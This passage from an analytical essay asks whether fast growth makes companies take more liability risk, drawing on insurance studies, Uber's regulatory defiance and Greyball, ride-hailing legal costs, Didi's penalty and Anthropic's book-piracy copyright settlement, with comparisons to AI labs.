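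Larger companies, those with less debt, and those whose managers held more stock options were more likely to drop their cover. Some very heavily indebted companies dropped it too, perhaps because they had little left to protect.

A simplified version of their model shows why a large company might drop its insurance without caring any less about lawsuits:

expected cost of liability = p × (L + q × C)

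Here p is the chance of a loss and L is its average size. The chance that the loss causes financial distress, such as trouble borrowing or paying suppliers, is q, and C is the extra cost if it does. Suppose a small company has a 5% chance of losing $200 million in a lawsuit, and that loss has a 50% chance of causing distress that costs another $400 million. Its expected cost is $20 million. A company large enough to avoid distress has an expected cost of $10 million for the same lawsuit, so it has less reason to pay a high insurance premium.

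Five years later, the companies that had stopped buying insurance had reduced their overall risk more than those that kept it. Beatty and colleagues had no data on whether these companies also made their products safer. In theory they should have, because an uninsured company saves the full cost of every accident it prevents.

These studies make it unlikely that companies generally ignore liability. Even DuPont, which kept using PFOA, may have weighed the expected penalties and judged them too small and too distant to justify stopping. But companies may respond to liability without making their products any safer, for example by buying another business, paying out their cash or changing their insurance.

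### What this implies about growth itself

Only the studies of banks and mines follow growth or rising demand closely, and in both industries companies took more risk as business expanded. The mining evidence is more convincing about cause because the mines did not control the price of their metal. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that companies cut back on precautions that interrupt production as sales become more valuable, even if they care about accidents as much as before.

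If AI labs behave like mines, a lab in a boom might hire more safety staff and buy better monitoring software but give its testers less time with each model. An outsider who looked only at its safety budget would think it had become more careful.

The effect could be larger when the victims are strangers. A mine pays for injuries to its miners through insurance and higher wages, but research on reputational losses suggests that customers rarely punish a company for harming outsiders. In the mining model, this would mean a lower κ, which gives the company less reason to hold back as the price rises.

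None of these studies covers a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year, as Anthropic's did, so the size of the effect at a lab is a guess. It probably also varies between labs. The startups in *Venture Fraud* had very different records depending on who controlled the board, even after accounting for company size and funding. Fast growth probably makes a typical lab somewhat less willing to wait, but growth rate alone is unlikely to be enough to predict whether a lab will delay a dangerous release.

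## How ride-hailing companies treated the law while they grew

Ride-hailing companies let passengers order a car through a phone app. The largest, Uber, started in San Francisco in 2010. Within about five years it was the world's most valuable private start-up, although officials in many cities had told it its service was illegal. Two early rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, faced the same California rules at the same time, so comparing them with Uber makes it easier to judge how much of Uber's conduct came from its growth.

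### What taxi law required

Most large American cities license taxis, set their fares and limit the number of licences. New York increased its taxi licences only from about 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years (Barry and Pollman, *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, 2016).

In California, cities regulated taxis, and the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated limousines and other cars that passengers had to book in advance. A small limousine had to carry $750,000 of liability insurance, while a private driver needed only $15,000 of cover for an injury to one person. A carpool needed no licence if people were sharing a trip to work and the driver was not mainly trying to make a profit.

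App-based rides fell between these categories. The law set no minimum notice for booking a limousine, so a request sent three minutes before pick-up might count as an advance booking. Some apps labeled the fare a suggested donation, which made a paid ride look more like a carpool. The companies also argued that they only connected drivers with passengers and did not provide transport.

The CPUC's safety staff disagreed, according to *Order Instituting Rulemaking*, a draft of the CPUC order that opened a review of the rules in December 2012. They pointed out that most of the companies set or suggested the fare, collected the money and owned the brand that passengers recognised.

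### Who took the risk first

Uber began with professional limousine drivers, so the early dispute was about whether the company itself needed a licence. In October 2010, when Uber was a few months old, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission told it to stop operating without one. Barry and Pollman cite a report that Uber ignored an early order of this kind in San Francisco.

By the summer of 2012, Lyft and Sidecar had gone further by offering rides from ordinary people in their own cars. In August the CPUC ordered both companies to stop, and in November it fined them and Uber $20,000 each. Each fine was less than 0.1% of the $35 million that Sidecar, the smallest of the three, had raised from investors by 2015.

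In 2013 the staff of the California Public Utilities Commission settled with all three companies and let them keep operating while the commission wrote new rules. Outside California, Uber still used licensed drivers almost exclusively. It had stayed out of the unlicensed business for more than a year while its rivals expanded.

### Uber's 2013 policy paper

*Principled Innovation*, a policy paper Uber published in April 2013, explained why the company was changing course. Uber wrote that it had held back because drivers without commercial licences might face fines or criminal charges. It accused Lyft and Sidecar of betting that Uber would be too wary to follow them, and that regulators would not stop them before they had "a critical mass of consumer support".

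In the full version of the paper (2013), Uber said that both bets were paying off. Its drivers had to buy commercial insurance and spend thousands of dollars on licences, while its rivals' drivers avoided these costs and offered much cheaper rides.

Uber then announced that if a rival operated somewhere for 30 days without direct enforcement, it would treat the regulators' inaction as "tacit approval" and launch its own service with unlicensed drivers. If regulators enforced the law clearly and consistently within those 30 days, Uber would stay out. It named Austin and Philadelphia as cities that were enforcing the law, and New York, Seattle, Chicago and Boston among those that were not. It also promised at least $1 million of insurance per incident and stricter background checks than local regulators required.

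In effect, Uber was letting its rivals test the chance of punishment, p in the decision rule. How much it could learn from 30 quiet days depends on how quickly regulators act:

chance of a later crackdown = c(1 − e) ÷ [c(1 − e) + (1 − c)]

Here c is the chance, as estimated before the rival launched, that the regulators will ever crack down, and e is the chance that a crackdown, if it is coming, happens within 30 days. Suppose c is 40%. If e is 75%, a month without a crackdown lowers the chance of one to about 14%. But if e is only 10%, Uber learns almost nothing from that month, because the chance falls only to 37.5%.

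Californian regulators were slow to penalize Uber. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) fined it $20,000 two years after first sending it a warning letter. Uber acknowledged that some regulators might be working on new rules and waiting to see how the business developed, which would not mean they approved of it.

A public statement like this is weaker evidence than a private memo. Uber was trying to persuade regulators and embarrass its rivals, so it had reason to exaggerate its own caution and the rivals' recklessness. But it committed itself to a specific rule, and outsiders could later check whether Uber followed it.

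Two months after the paper appeared, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip with a casual driver "a criminal misdemeanor", according to Edelman (2017) in *Uber Can’t Be Fixed*. Edelman observes that Uber could have sued Lyft or complained to regulators about unfair competition. Instead, Uber copied Lyft, and other companies then used unlicensed drivers too.

### California writes a new law

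Uber told the California Public Utilities Commission in January 2013 that the commission had no authority over it. Sidecar also claimed to be exempt, while Lyft asked the commission to regulate only what public safety required.

In its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), the commission rejected the companies' claims that they were exempt but let them keep operating. It created a new legal category, the transportation network company, for businesses that use an app to connect passengers with people driving their own cars. Each company had to get a permit, check its drivers' criminal records, train its drivers, and ban drugs and alcohol.

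The proposed rules also required $1 million of insurance per incident, more than a small limousine needed, according to Auto Rental News. Sidecar said it "couldn't be more pleased", and Uber's *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) was also favourable. The rules would cost the companies money but make their business legal.

### Growing too big to ban

Barry and Pollman use the term "regulatory entrepreneurs" for companies that count on getting the law changed, and Uber is the best-known example. Google was also one in its work on self-driving cars, although its search engine was plainly legal. Such a company does not need a new statute if officials credibly promise not to enforce the old one.

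Such companies often start in a legal grey area without asking permission. If their technology is new, they can argue that lawmakers never had it in mind. They then try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators act, even if that means losing money on each sale. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. The low fares won it passengers who would complain if a politician tried to take the service away.

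When regulators act against Uber, the company asks its users to object. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, Uber sent its users there the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers, and a few weeks later the state gave Uber and Lyft temporary permits. In New York, Uber's supporters sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days opposing the mayor's plan to limit its growth, and the city dropped the plan.

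A ride-hailing company that breaks many rules while growing fast may have planned to do both from the start, so growth did not necessarily make it reckless.

Barry and Pollman expect the strategy to work best for a company that can add users quickly, reach them easily and appeal to both rich and ordinary people. Officials listen to affluent voters, but a driver who needs the income makes a more sympathetic case on television. The type of penalty also matters, because a company can pay a small fine and carry on, but its executives will be more careful if they could go to prison. Payment companies took fewer chances in states where moving money without a licence is a felony.

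City and state laws are easier for a company to challenge than national ones, because it can choose where to fight and survive a few defeats. Politicians are also easier to influence than judges. The music-sharing service Napster and the television-streaming company Aereo both went bankrupt after losing copyright cases in federal court. Napster gained users from the publicity around its case, but those users could not help it win.

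In *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, the law professor Michael Kang adds that popularity gives a company little protection against private plaintiffs, who don't need votes. This limits what AI labs could gain from the strategy. Millions of users might persuade a state legislature to drop a safety bill, but a chatbot's popularity gives an author no reason to drop a lawsuit over copied books.

### Can breaking the law improve it?

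Kang defends the strategy in some cases. Taxi rules had protected existing companies from competition for decades, and few voters paid attention to them. By launching without permission, Uber and Lyft forced officials to decide whether those rules still made sense after the public had tried the alternative. In some places and industries, the public did not side with the companies, and Kang gives electric scooters as an example.

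California's decision fits this defence fairly well, since it allowed more competition and required far more insurance than private drivers had to carry. Supporters can also point to the early car and aviation industries, which faced similar problems with old laws. Harvard Business Review (2016) made this comparison and called the practice "spontaneous private deregulation".

A company's popularity is a poor test of a law that protects people who are not its customers. A pedestrian hit by an underinsured car may never have used the app, and riders who enjoy cheap fares have little reason to think about pedestrians. Barry and Pollman are cautiously optimistic about regulatory entrepreneurs, but they describe a similar problem in which a town votes to relax its pollution rules because the river carries the pollution to other towns. They also note that Uber often pushed for less insurance and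 weaker background checks than regulators wanted. A company can therefore be right that taxi licences are too scarce and still use its popularity to win worse safety rules.

### Greyball

In March 2017, the New York Times revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to avoid officials who were trying to enforce the law. Uber identified accounts it believed belonged to these officials, then hid its available cars from them or refused their rides.

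According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber admitted using the tool in Portland, Oregon, for two weeks in December 2014, just after launching there without permits. It had tagged 17 accounts, and investigators traced 16 of them to government officials. Three of the tagged users tried to order cars, and Uber turned down 29 requests.

The investigators also looked for signs that Uber had kept evading inspectors after the city legalised its service in April 2015. They compared inspections at the airport, where inspectors could walk up to waiting drivers without using the app, with inspections elsewhere. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to inspectors elsewhere, those drivers should have passed more often, but the results were similar. The investigators found no evidence of continued evasion, though they warned that this did not prove there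 had been none.

They also surveyed 60 other agencies, of which 17 replied. Seven had suspected a company of using such software, and four said they had evidence, though one had only anecdotal evidence. Agencies with suspicions may have been more likely to reply, so these results are weak evidence of how common the practice was.

Fortune (2017) reported that Uber acknowledged its Greyball tool and said it would stop using it against regulators. The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation. Portland decided not to penalise the company, according to Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017).

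Uber's general counsel, its top lawyer, approved Greyball, so the tool is hard to explain as the mistake of a start-up too busy for legal questions. Greyball also weakens the excuse that the law was unclear, because a company that wanted a court to settle an honest disagreement would not have needed to hide its cars from inspectors. Uber was reducing its chance of being held liable by making violations harder to detect.

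### Where defiance failed

Portland ordered Uber to stop soon after the launch and sued it. Uber kept operating at first, but agreed during the lawsuit to leave on 21 December 2014, 16 days after city officers first tried to book its cars. It returned the following April with a permit, under trial rules that banned companies from blocking officials. Although its defiance failed in court, Uber had most of what it wanted within a few months. It had already started operating in Portland's suburbs, and more than 7,000 people had signed its petition within four hours.

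Uber had less success in France. It refused to close UberPop, its service with unlicensed drivers, after a new transport law made the service illegal. Barry and Pollman report that Uber kept advertising and paid its drivers' fines. In July 2015, after police had detained two of its executives, Uber suspended UberPop nationwide. Barry and Pollman's conditions would predict this outcome, because the law was national and the executives personally faced criminal charges.

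### Three companies under the same rules

| | Uber | Lyft | Sidecar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First used unlicensed drivers | After its rivals | By summer 2012 | By summer 2012 |
| Position in California's 2013 review | Denied that the CPUC had authority | Asked for safety rules only | Claimed to be exempt |
| Blocking inspectors in Portland | Admitted it | Denied it; investigators found no evidence | – |
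| Money raised by 2015 | $6.9 billion | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Later history | Became by far the largest | Became Uber's main US rival | Stopped offering rides at the end of 2015 |

Sidecar took the same early legal risk as Lyft and still failed, so breaking the rules first did not guarantee growth. Lack of money is a more likely reason for its failure than its attitude to the law, though many other differences could have mattered.

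Uber, by contrast, waited for more than a year and still became the largest. In the earlier model of delay, a faster-growing company loses much more revenue by waiting only if its late product never catches up. Uber's did, helped by the customers its licensed service already had and by far more capital than its rivals. Uber thought at the time that waiting was putting it at a disadvantage, but it may have overestimated how much.

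Lyft sometimes showed as little respect for the law as Uber did. When it prepared to launch in New York in 2014, the state's attorney general complained that it had "simply waltzed into New York and set up shop" despite warnings from three agencies. But Lyft was never found to have hidden from Portland's inspectors, as Uber was with its Greyball software. The two companies competed for the same passengers, so rivalry alone cannot explain Greyball, though Uber's size or leadership might.

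All three companies are still fairly well known, but most start-ups that broke the rules and failed are not. Suppose 100 start-ups break the law and 100 wait for permission. Courts close 50 of the lawbreakers, while two other lawbreakers and one company that waited become giants. Someone who studied only the three giants would see that two had broken the law and might recommend doing so, because they wouldn't know about the 50 that closed.

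Some of the forgotten companies failed before the law became a problem. Cherry, a car-washing start-up that would probably have needed new zoning laws in many cities, closed because it had too few customers.

### Did growth make them bolder?

The companies took legal risks before most of their growth. Uber was a few months old when it received its first order to stop, and Lyft and Sidecar were small when they began using unlicensed drivers. They had hardly any sales to lose by waiting, but the growth they hoped for may have mattered, since investors were paying for it.

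Uber said it began using unlicensed drivers in 2013 because Lyft and Sidecar were offering cheaper rides and regulators were not stopping them. Until then Uber, the market leader, had been the most cautious of the three about unlicensed drivers, which is what we would expect if companies with more to lose take fewer risks.

Uber became bolder as it expanded. In 2013 it promised to stay out of places where regulators enforced the law promptly. The next year in Portland, it kept operating after the city had ordered it to stop and sued it, and it blocked the city's inspectors. Growth could have caused this by increasing how much money each closed city cost Uber. But by early 2015 Uber's approach had also succeeded in about 30 North American markets, and a company that has seen so many regulators give way will expect the next one to as well. Uber could then take more risk without caring any less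 about liability.

Uber's finances are too poorly documented to show whether it took more risks when it was growing faster. Barry and Pollman cite a 2015 report of $410 million in revenue and a $470 million operating loss, but a single report is not enough to make that comparison. Expansion also brought Uber into contact with more regulators, so it would have had more legal disputes even if it had behaved the same way in every city.

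Portland is a better comparison because Uber kept growing there after the city legalised its service, and investigators found no sign that it kept blocking inspectors. The programme that included Greyball was still in use elsewhere in 2017, mostly outside the United States. Growth alone therefore did not make Uber evade the law everywhere, and its conduct seems to have depended heavily on whether local law allowed its business.

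Uber's case also shows a weakness in the argument that valuable companies are careful. By late 2015 investors valued Uber at more than $60 billion, so it had a lot to lose from a ban. But it would also have lost much of that value by obeying the old taxi rules, which would have kept most of its drivers off the road. An AI lab that could not build a competitive model without copying copyrighted works would be in a similar position. But a lab deciding whether to test a model for another month could do the testing and still have a business.

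## What legal risk finally cost the ride-hailing companies

Most of Uber's large legal bills arrived after the company had grown so much that about a week's revenue would have covered any one of them. Claims by injured and assaulted passengers are harder to outgrow because they increase with the number of rides, and nobody yet knows what they will cost.

### Fines and settlements

The table lists Uber's main legal outcomes with a known cost and gives each sum as a percentage of Uber's worldwide revenue that year. Revenue for 2023 and 2024 comes from *Note 13* (2026) of Uber's annual accounts, and earlier figures come from its 2019 listing prospectus and later annual reports.

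| Case | Conduct began | Settled or fined | Sum | Revenue when conduct began | Revenue when settled or fined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's trade secrets | 2016 | 2018 | $245m, in shares | $3.8bn (6.4%) | $11.3bn (2.2%) |
| Concealed data breach | 2016 | 2018 | $148m | $3.8bn (3.8%) | $11.3bn (1.3%) |
| New Jersey unemployment contributions | 2014 | 2022 | $100m | $0.5bn (20%) | $31.9bn (0.3%) |
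| New York drivers' pay | 2014 | 2023 | $290m | $0.5bn (59%) | $37.3bn (0.8%) |
| Australian taxi operators | 2014 | 2024 | about $178m | $0.5bn (36%) | $44.0bn (0.4%) |
| Massachusetts drivers' status | 2020 or earlier | 2024 | $148m | $11.1bn (1.3%) | $44.0bn (0.3%) |
| Dutch data protection fine | 2021 | 2024 | about $324m | $17.5bn (1.9%) | $44.0bn (0.7%) |

These total about $1.4 billion. Four of the seven concern how Uber launched its service or treated its drivers, and the other three concern data and technology. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused Uber of using designs that a former Waymo engineer had taken. In the data breach, hackers copied the details of 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and did not disclose the breach for a year. The Dutch regulator fined Uber for sending drivers' data to the United States without proper protection,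 and Uber said it would challenge the fine.

In some cases the companies paid much less than the original demand. New Jersey, for example, had first asked for about $650 million. In 2016 Uber offered up to $100 million to settle a class action by drivers in California and Massachusetts, but a judge rejected the offer as too low. An appeals court then ruled that most of the drivers had to take their claims to private arbitration one at a time, and Uber settled the class action for $20 million. But tens of thousands of drivers filed for arbitration, and Uber told investors in 2019 that settling with most of them would cost at least $146 million.

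Other disputes are still open. In its first-quarter report, Uber (2026) says that California's attorney general is suing over drivers' status before December 2020. Uber also says it has paid about $1.8 billion to the British tax authority so that it can appeal a sales tax demand. That is more than all the amounts in the table combined, although Uber expects to get the money back.

### How growth shrank the New York bill

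New York's attorney general found that between 2014 and 2017 Uber had taken sales tax and a fee out of drivers' pay when passengers should have paid them. Uber's revenue was $495 million in 2014 and $37.3 billion in 2023, when it settled:

$290 million ÷ $495 million ≈ 59%

$290 million ÷ $37,281 million ≈ 0.8%

So a bill that would have taken seven months' revenue in 2014 took about three days' revenue in 2023.

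The first percentage overstates Uber's risk in 2014. The deductions continued for years, and most of them probably came later, when Uber had many more drivers. The settlement would have been 3.7% of Uber's 2017 revenue of $7.9 billion. Delay also made the settlement cheaper, because $290 million due in nine years is worth about $123 million today at a discount rate of 10%.

None of this shows how much weight Uber's managers gave to liability, since in 2014 they could not have known that revenue would grow 75-fold. The settlement also mostly repaid drivers money that Uber had kept, so a manager who foresaw it exactly would have expected little profit from the deductions beyond interest-free use of the money.

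### Costs that no court ordered

In September 2017, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, citing among other things its failure to report serious crimes properly. Uber could keep operating while it appealed. At the 2018 hearing it conceded that the refusal was right, described its new managers and rules, and won a 15-month licence. The authority refused again in 2019 after finding that unauthorised drivers had used other people's accounts for at least 14,000 trips, and a court restored the licence in 2020. Uber never had to leave London, but it left Denmark in 2017 after a new law required fare meters in its cars.

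Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned in June 2017 when five large investors demanded it, after months of scandal over sexual harassment at the company, the Waymo lawsuit and Greyball. In January 2018 a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank bought existing shares at a price that valued Uber at $48 billion, roughly $20 billion less than before, though SoftBank also bought some new shares at the old valuation. The drop was about 14 times the total in the table, but legal trouble was only part of the reason for it, since Uber was also losing billions of dollars a year.

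In August 2020, a California judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors, but the order was on hold during an appeal. Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent more than $200 million backing Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let drivers remain contractors with some guaranteed pay and benefits. Voters passed it that November. Uber said in its annual report for 2025, reproduced by Equibles, that complying with the measure should not materially affect its results. The attorney general's case continues because the measure did not cancel claims for earlier years.

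Uber's insurance costs grow with its business because every extra trip adds some risk of a crash. Uber insures part of this risk through a company it owns and sets money aside for claims it expects to pay. The reserves it expects to use within a year rose from $2.75 billion in 2024 to $3.39 billion in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Uber Technologies, Inc*, a copy of its balance sheet. That was a 23% increase, while trips rose by 20%.

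Insurance makes a company pay for accidents before victims reach court. Uber passes much of the cost on to riders, and its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, blamed higher insurance costs for a slowdown in American trips in 2024 (Transport Topics, *Uber Shares Slump on Muted Bookings in US Rides Business*). This gives Uber a reason to prevent accidents, but also to lobby. In 2025 California reduced the cover that ride-hailing companies must carry against uninsured drivers from $1 million to $300,000 per incident. Uber also campaigned to limit what injury lawyers could earn, until it reached a deal with them in June 2026 that still needed lawmakers' approval (Cortright, 2026, *Lawyers Reach Deal With Uber Ending Bid To Limit Their Payouts*). Insurance costs may therefore fall without rides becoming safer.

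### The passenger assault cases

Thousands of passengers say that Uber drivers sexually assaulted or harassed them and that the company should have protected them. Verus' *Updates From the Consolidated MDL*, drawing on a Law.com report from July 2026, puts pending federal lawsuits at nearly 4,000. An earlier count in Best Law Firms' *Uber's Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims* was nearly 3,400 federal cases and more than 500 in California's state courts.

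Courts are trying a few cases first so that both sides can judge what the rest are worth.

| Case | Year of the alleged assault | Result | Damages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California state court, 2025 | 2016 | Uber negligent, but not a substantial cause of the harm | None |
| Arizona, federal, February 2026 | 2023 | Uber liable for its driver | $8.5m |
| North Carolina, federal, April 2026 | 2019 | Uber liable for its driver | $5,000 |
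| Third federal test case, October 2026 | – | Settled before opening statements | – |

The Arizona jury rejected claims that Uber had been negligent or had designed its app badly, even though Uber's own software had scored the trip's risk at 0.81 out of 1 (JURIST, *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case*). It held Uber liable because the driver appeared to be acting for the company. The plaintiff, Jaylynn Dean, had asked for $120 million in punitive damages and received none (Poritz, *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits*). In March, Uber asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that Arizona law does not allow this kind of liability (Law360, *In re*).

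In the North Carolina case, the driver grabbed the passenger's thigh and threatened her. Daily Journal's *Plaintiffs in 2nd Uber federal bellwether case win much lower verdict* (2026) attributes the small award partly to a 24-hour limit on damages. In the third federal case, Uber settled with a Texas woman less than 48 hours after the court chose a jury, according to Co-lead Plaintiffs' Counsel's *Uber Settles Background Check Sexual Assault Case* (2026).

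These results are almost useless for estimating Uber's total liability. If 4,000 claims each cost as much as the Arizona verdict, Uber would owe $34 billion, more than a fifth of its market value of $153 billion in August 2026. At the North Carolina figure for each claim, it would owe $20 million. The judge overseeing the federal cases has asked for a new set of test cases to make the claims easier to value.

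Bloomberg Government's *Uber Unfazed by Sexual Assault Trial Verdicts* (2026) reports that Uber's lead trial lawyer said in April that the company was "in no way deterred" and that the verdicts had lowered unrealistic hopes of large settlements. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, drew the opposite lesson from the Arizona case, saying in Daily Journal's *Lyft sexual assault cases consolidated as Uber hit with $8.5M verdict* (2026) that plaintiffs often do worse in early test trials and improve as their lawyers refine their arguments. Both spoke before Uber settled the October case. Uber may have settled because it feared a large verdict or simply because the price was low.

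In September 2026, an arbitrator also ordered Uber to pay $40 million to the parents of a passenger who was killed by a car in 2023 after her Uber driver left her beside a California freeway. CalMatters' *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (2026) reports that the arbitrator rejected Uber's argument that Proposition 22 protected it. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) reports that he also rejected its claim to be only a technology platform.

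Other payments are secret. In the same month, Uber settled with a Georgia teenager who said the company had allowed traffickers to use its service. A judge had already ruled that Khosrowshahi would have to testify. *Uber settles Georgia teen's sex trafficking lawsuit* (Manins, 2026) reports that the sum is confidential, so outsiders can't add up what Uber has paid for injuries.

### A liability that grows with use and arrives late

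More rides mean more chances for a driver to attack a passenger, even if each ride becomes safer. Uber's first American safety report counted 2,936 reports of serious sexual assault in 2017 and 3,045 in 2018. Trips rose from about 1 billion to 1.3 billion, so the rate fell by about a fifth even though the total rose. Bloomberg Tax's *Uber Lawyers Unfazed After Passenger Sexual Assault Verdicts* reports that Uber tells juries assaults make up far less than 1% of rides. But with billions of rides a year, even one assault per million would mean thousands of victims.

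The claims also take years to reach a verdict. The woman in the California trial said a driver assaulted her in 2016. She sued in 2021 and lost in 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Found Not Liable in First US Trial* (2025). Victims may wait before they come forward, and courts take years to prepare thousands of similar cases. Until May 2018, Uber also required passengers to take such claims to private arbitration.

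When a company is growing, this delay makes its current legal payments a poor guide to the harm it is now causing. If the number of claims per trip and the average payment stay the same, then:

payments this year ÷ liability created this year = 1 ÷ (1 + g)^D

Here g is the yearly growth in trips and D is the number of years between a trip and the payment. With Uber's growth of 20% and a seven-year delay, this year's payments would be 28% of what this year's trips will eventually cost. If trips doubled every year, the figure would be less than 1%. Managers who judged the danger by this year's payments would badly underestimate it, even if they cared about liability as much as they should.

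### Didi and a regulator with more power

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Within days, China's internet regulator opened a security review, stopped Didi from signing up new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. Chinese officials had reportedly urged Didi to delay the listing until it had checked its data security.

The fine, imposed in July 2022, was 8.03 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), or 4.6% of Didi's 2021 revenue. That was a larger share than any fine or settlement in Uber's table, measured against Uber's revenue in the year it was agreed or imposed. But Didi could easily afford the fine. The roughly 18-month ban on new users did more damage. Didi also had to withdraw from the New York exchange, and by then its shares had fallen more than 80% from their listing price.

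The support of Didi's hundreds of millions of users did not protect it from a national regulator that could remove an app overnight. Uber could appeal to voters, lobby a state legislature over a city's objections and keep operating during a court case, but these tactics were not much use against such a regulator.

### Did the gamble pay?

Taking legal risks was very profitable for Uber's earliest investors, who bought shares in 2010 when the company was worth a few million dollars. The $1.4 billion in legal costs in the table is less than 1% of Uber's value in August 2026. Those costs were also small next to Uber's ordinary losses, which totaled more than $30 billion before its first annual operating profit in 2023.

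People who bought Uber shares at the 2019 listing did much less well than earlier investors. They paid $45 a share, and Google Finance shows a price of $75.02 on 7 August 2026. Uber has never paid a dividend, so their return was about 7% a year. They became exposed to the unsettled legal claims after earlier investors had already made the largest gains.

Nobody knows how large Uber would have become if it had waited for permission, so comparing its value with its fines does not show that it needed to break the rules. Uber was late to start using unlicensed drivers and still kept its lead over Lyft. Some of the risks also had little to do with opening the taxi market. For example, Uber could have reported its data breach promptly and carried just as many passengers.

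For everyone else, the results were mixed. Passengers got cheaper and more convenient rides, and many drivers got flexible work. But in New York, the price of a taxi licence fell from more than $1 million in 2014 to less than $200,000 by 2018, which ruined some drivers who had borrowed to buy one. Reckless lending had helped to inflate those prices, so Uber and Lyft were not the only cause of the fall. The Australian taxi operators received compensation a decade after Uber launched there. A passenger assaulted by a driver in 2016 could wait nine years and receive nothing.

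### Why Uber became more careful

Uber changed after Khosrowshahi took over in August 2017. That November, he disclosed the data breach the company had hidden. In 2018 Uber stopped forcing passengers with sexual misconduct claims into arbitration, and in 2019 it published its first safety report. In 2021 it began sharing with Lyft the names of drivers banned for serious assaults, which Fortune (2026) lists among Uber's safety measures.

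Slower growth probably doesn't explain the first of these changes, because Uber's revenue roughly doubled in 2017, as it had in 2016. The listing cannot fully explain them either, since it came in May 2019, but the prospect of it might, because a company preparing to sell shares to the public has to open its records to auditors and lawyers. The most obvious cause is the new chief executive. He had no part in hiding the breach, so disclosing it was less damaging to him than it would have been to Kalanick.

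Still, liability may have helped to bring in the new chief executive. Uber had paid none of the sums in the table by June 2017, but the Waymo case and a criminal investigation were under way, and investors feared for the value of their shares. They could replace a chief executive within weeks, long before any court reached a verdict. London's refusal to renew Uber's licence then gave the new managers a strong reason to show they were different. Personal liability came later, in 2022, when a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing an investigation by hiding the breach.

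Parts of Uber remained careless after new managers took over. In March 2018 one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Federal investigators blamed the safety driver for watching her phone, but also criticised Uber's weak safety culture. Uber suspended its tests for nine months and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

Uber changed least where giving in to its opponents would have upended its business. It has kept fighting over drivers' status in several countries, and it spent money to get a new law passed in California. That suggests it became less willing to hide things from regulators but remained just as willing to take disputed legal positions it could defend in public. By the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was growing by 10% a year, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), but so much else had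 changed since 2017 that its better conduct can't be credited to slower growth.

### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

Ride-hailing companies and AI labs differ most in the size of the worst case. A dangerous driver can hurt only the people he meets, and Uber can remove him after the first report. Across billions of trips, separate accidents add up to a fairly predictable total, so Uber can set aside reserves for them. An AI lab serves millions of people with copies of the same model, so one flaw could harm many of them at once.

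For example, suppose a service has a million users and each faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000. The expected loss is $10 million. If the accidents are independent, about 100 people will be hurt and the total loss will almost always be close to $10 million. If instead a single flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting everyone, the expected loss is the same, but the actual loss will be either nothing or $100 billion. A company with such a flaw could go years without a claim and still not know how dangerous its product is.

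Uber's history is therefore a better guide to copyright disputes, privacy fines and scattered injuries than to a catastrophe. Even for those, Anthropic's faster growth limits the comparison. Uber's revenue roughly quadrupled in 2015 and doubled in each of the next two years, while Anthropic's grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. A fixed legal bill would shrink faster as a share of Anthropic's revenue, and by the time claims arrived, they would fall further short of the harm its products were then causing.

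Uber has argued for years that its drivers are independent and responsible for what they do, yet it lost a case in Arizona without being found careless. An AI lab whose own model gives a user lethal advice may be able to blame the user, but it has no independent contractor to blame.

A lab that sells the same model everywhere online has fewer local licences to lose than Uber did. But a national court or regulator could stop it from selling its main product nationwide, much as China's regulator stopped Didi from signing up new users.

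## What copyright claims have cost AI labs

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. This is the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also made public some of the company's internal messages, which show a little of how a young lab handled a legal risk it knew about.

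### What Anthropic downloaded

Anthropic was at most a month or two old when Ben Mann, one of its founders, downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Mann downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from another site, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic knew each time that the copies were pirated. It did not release Claude to the public until March 2023, so it had no sales to protect when it made these downloads.

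In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licences, then let the talks lapse. Instead, Anthropic bought millions of print books, often second-hand, for many millions of dollars. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic also kept the pirated files it already had.

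### What the judge allowed

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and the company argued that all its copying was fair use. This American doctrine lets people copy a work without permission in some circumstances, depending largely on why they copy it and whether doing so harms the market for the original.

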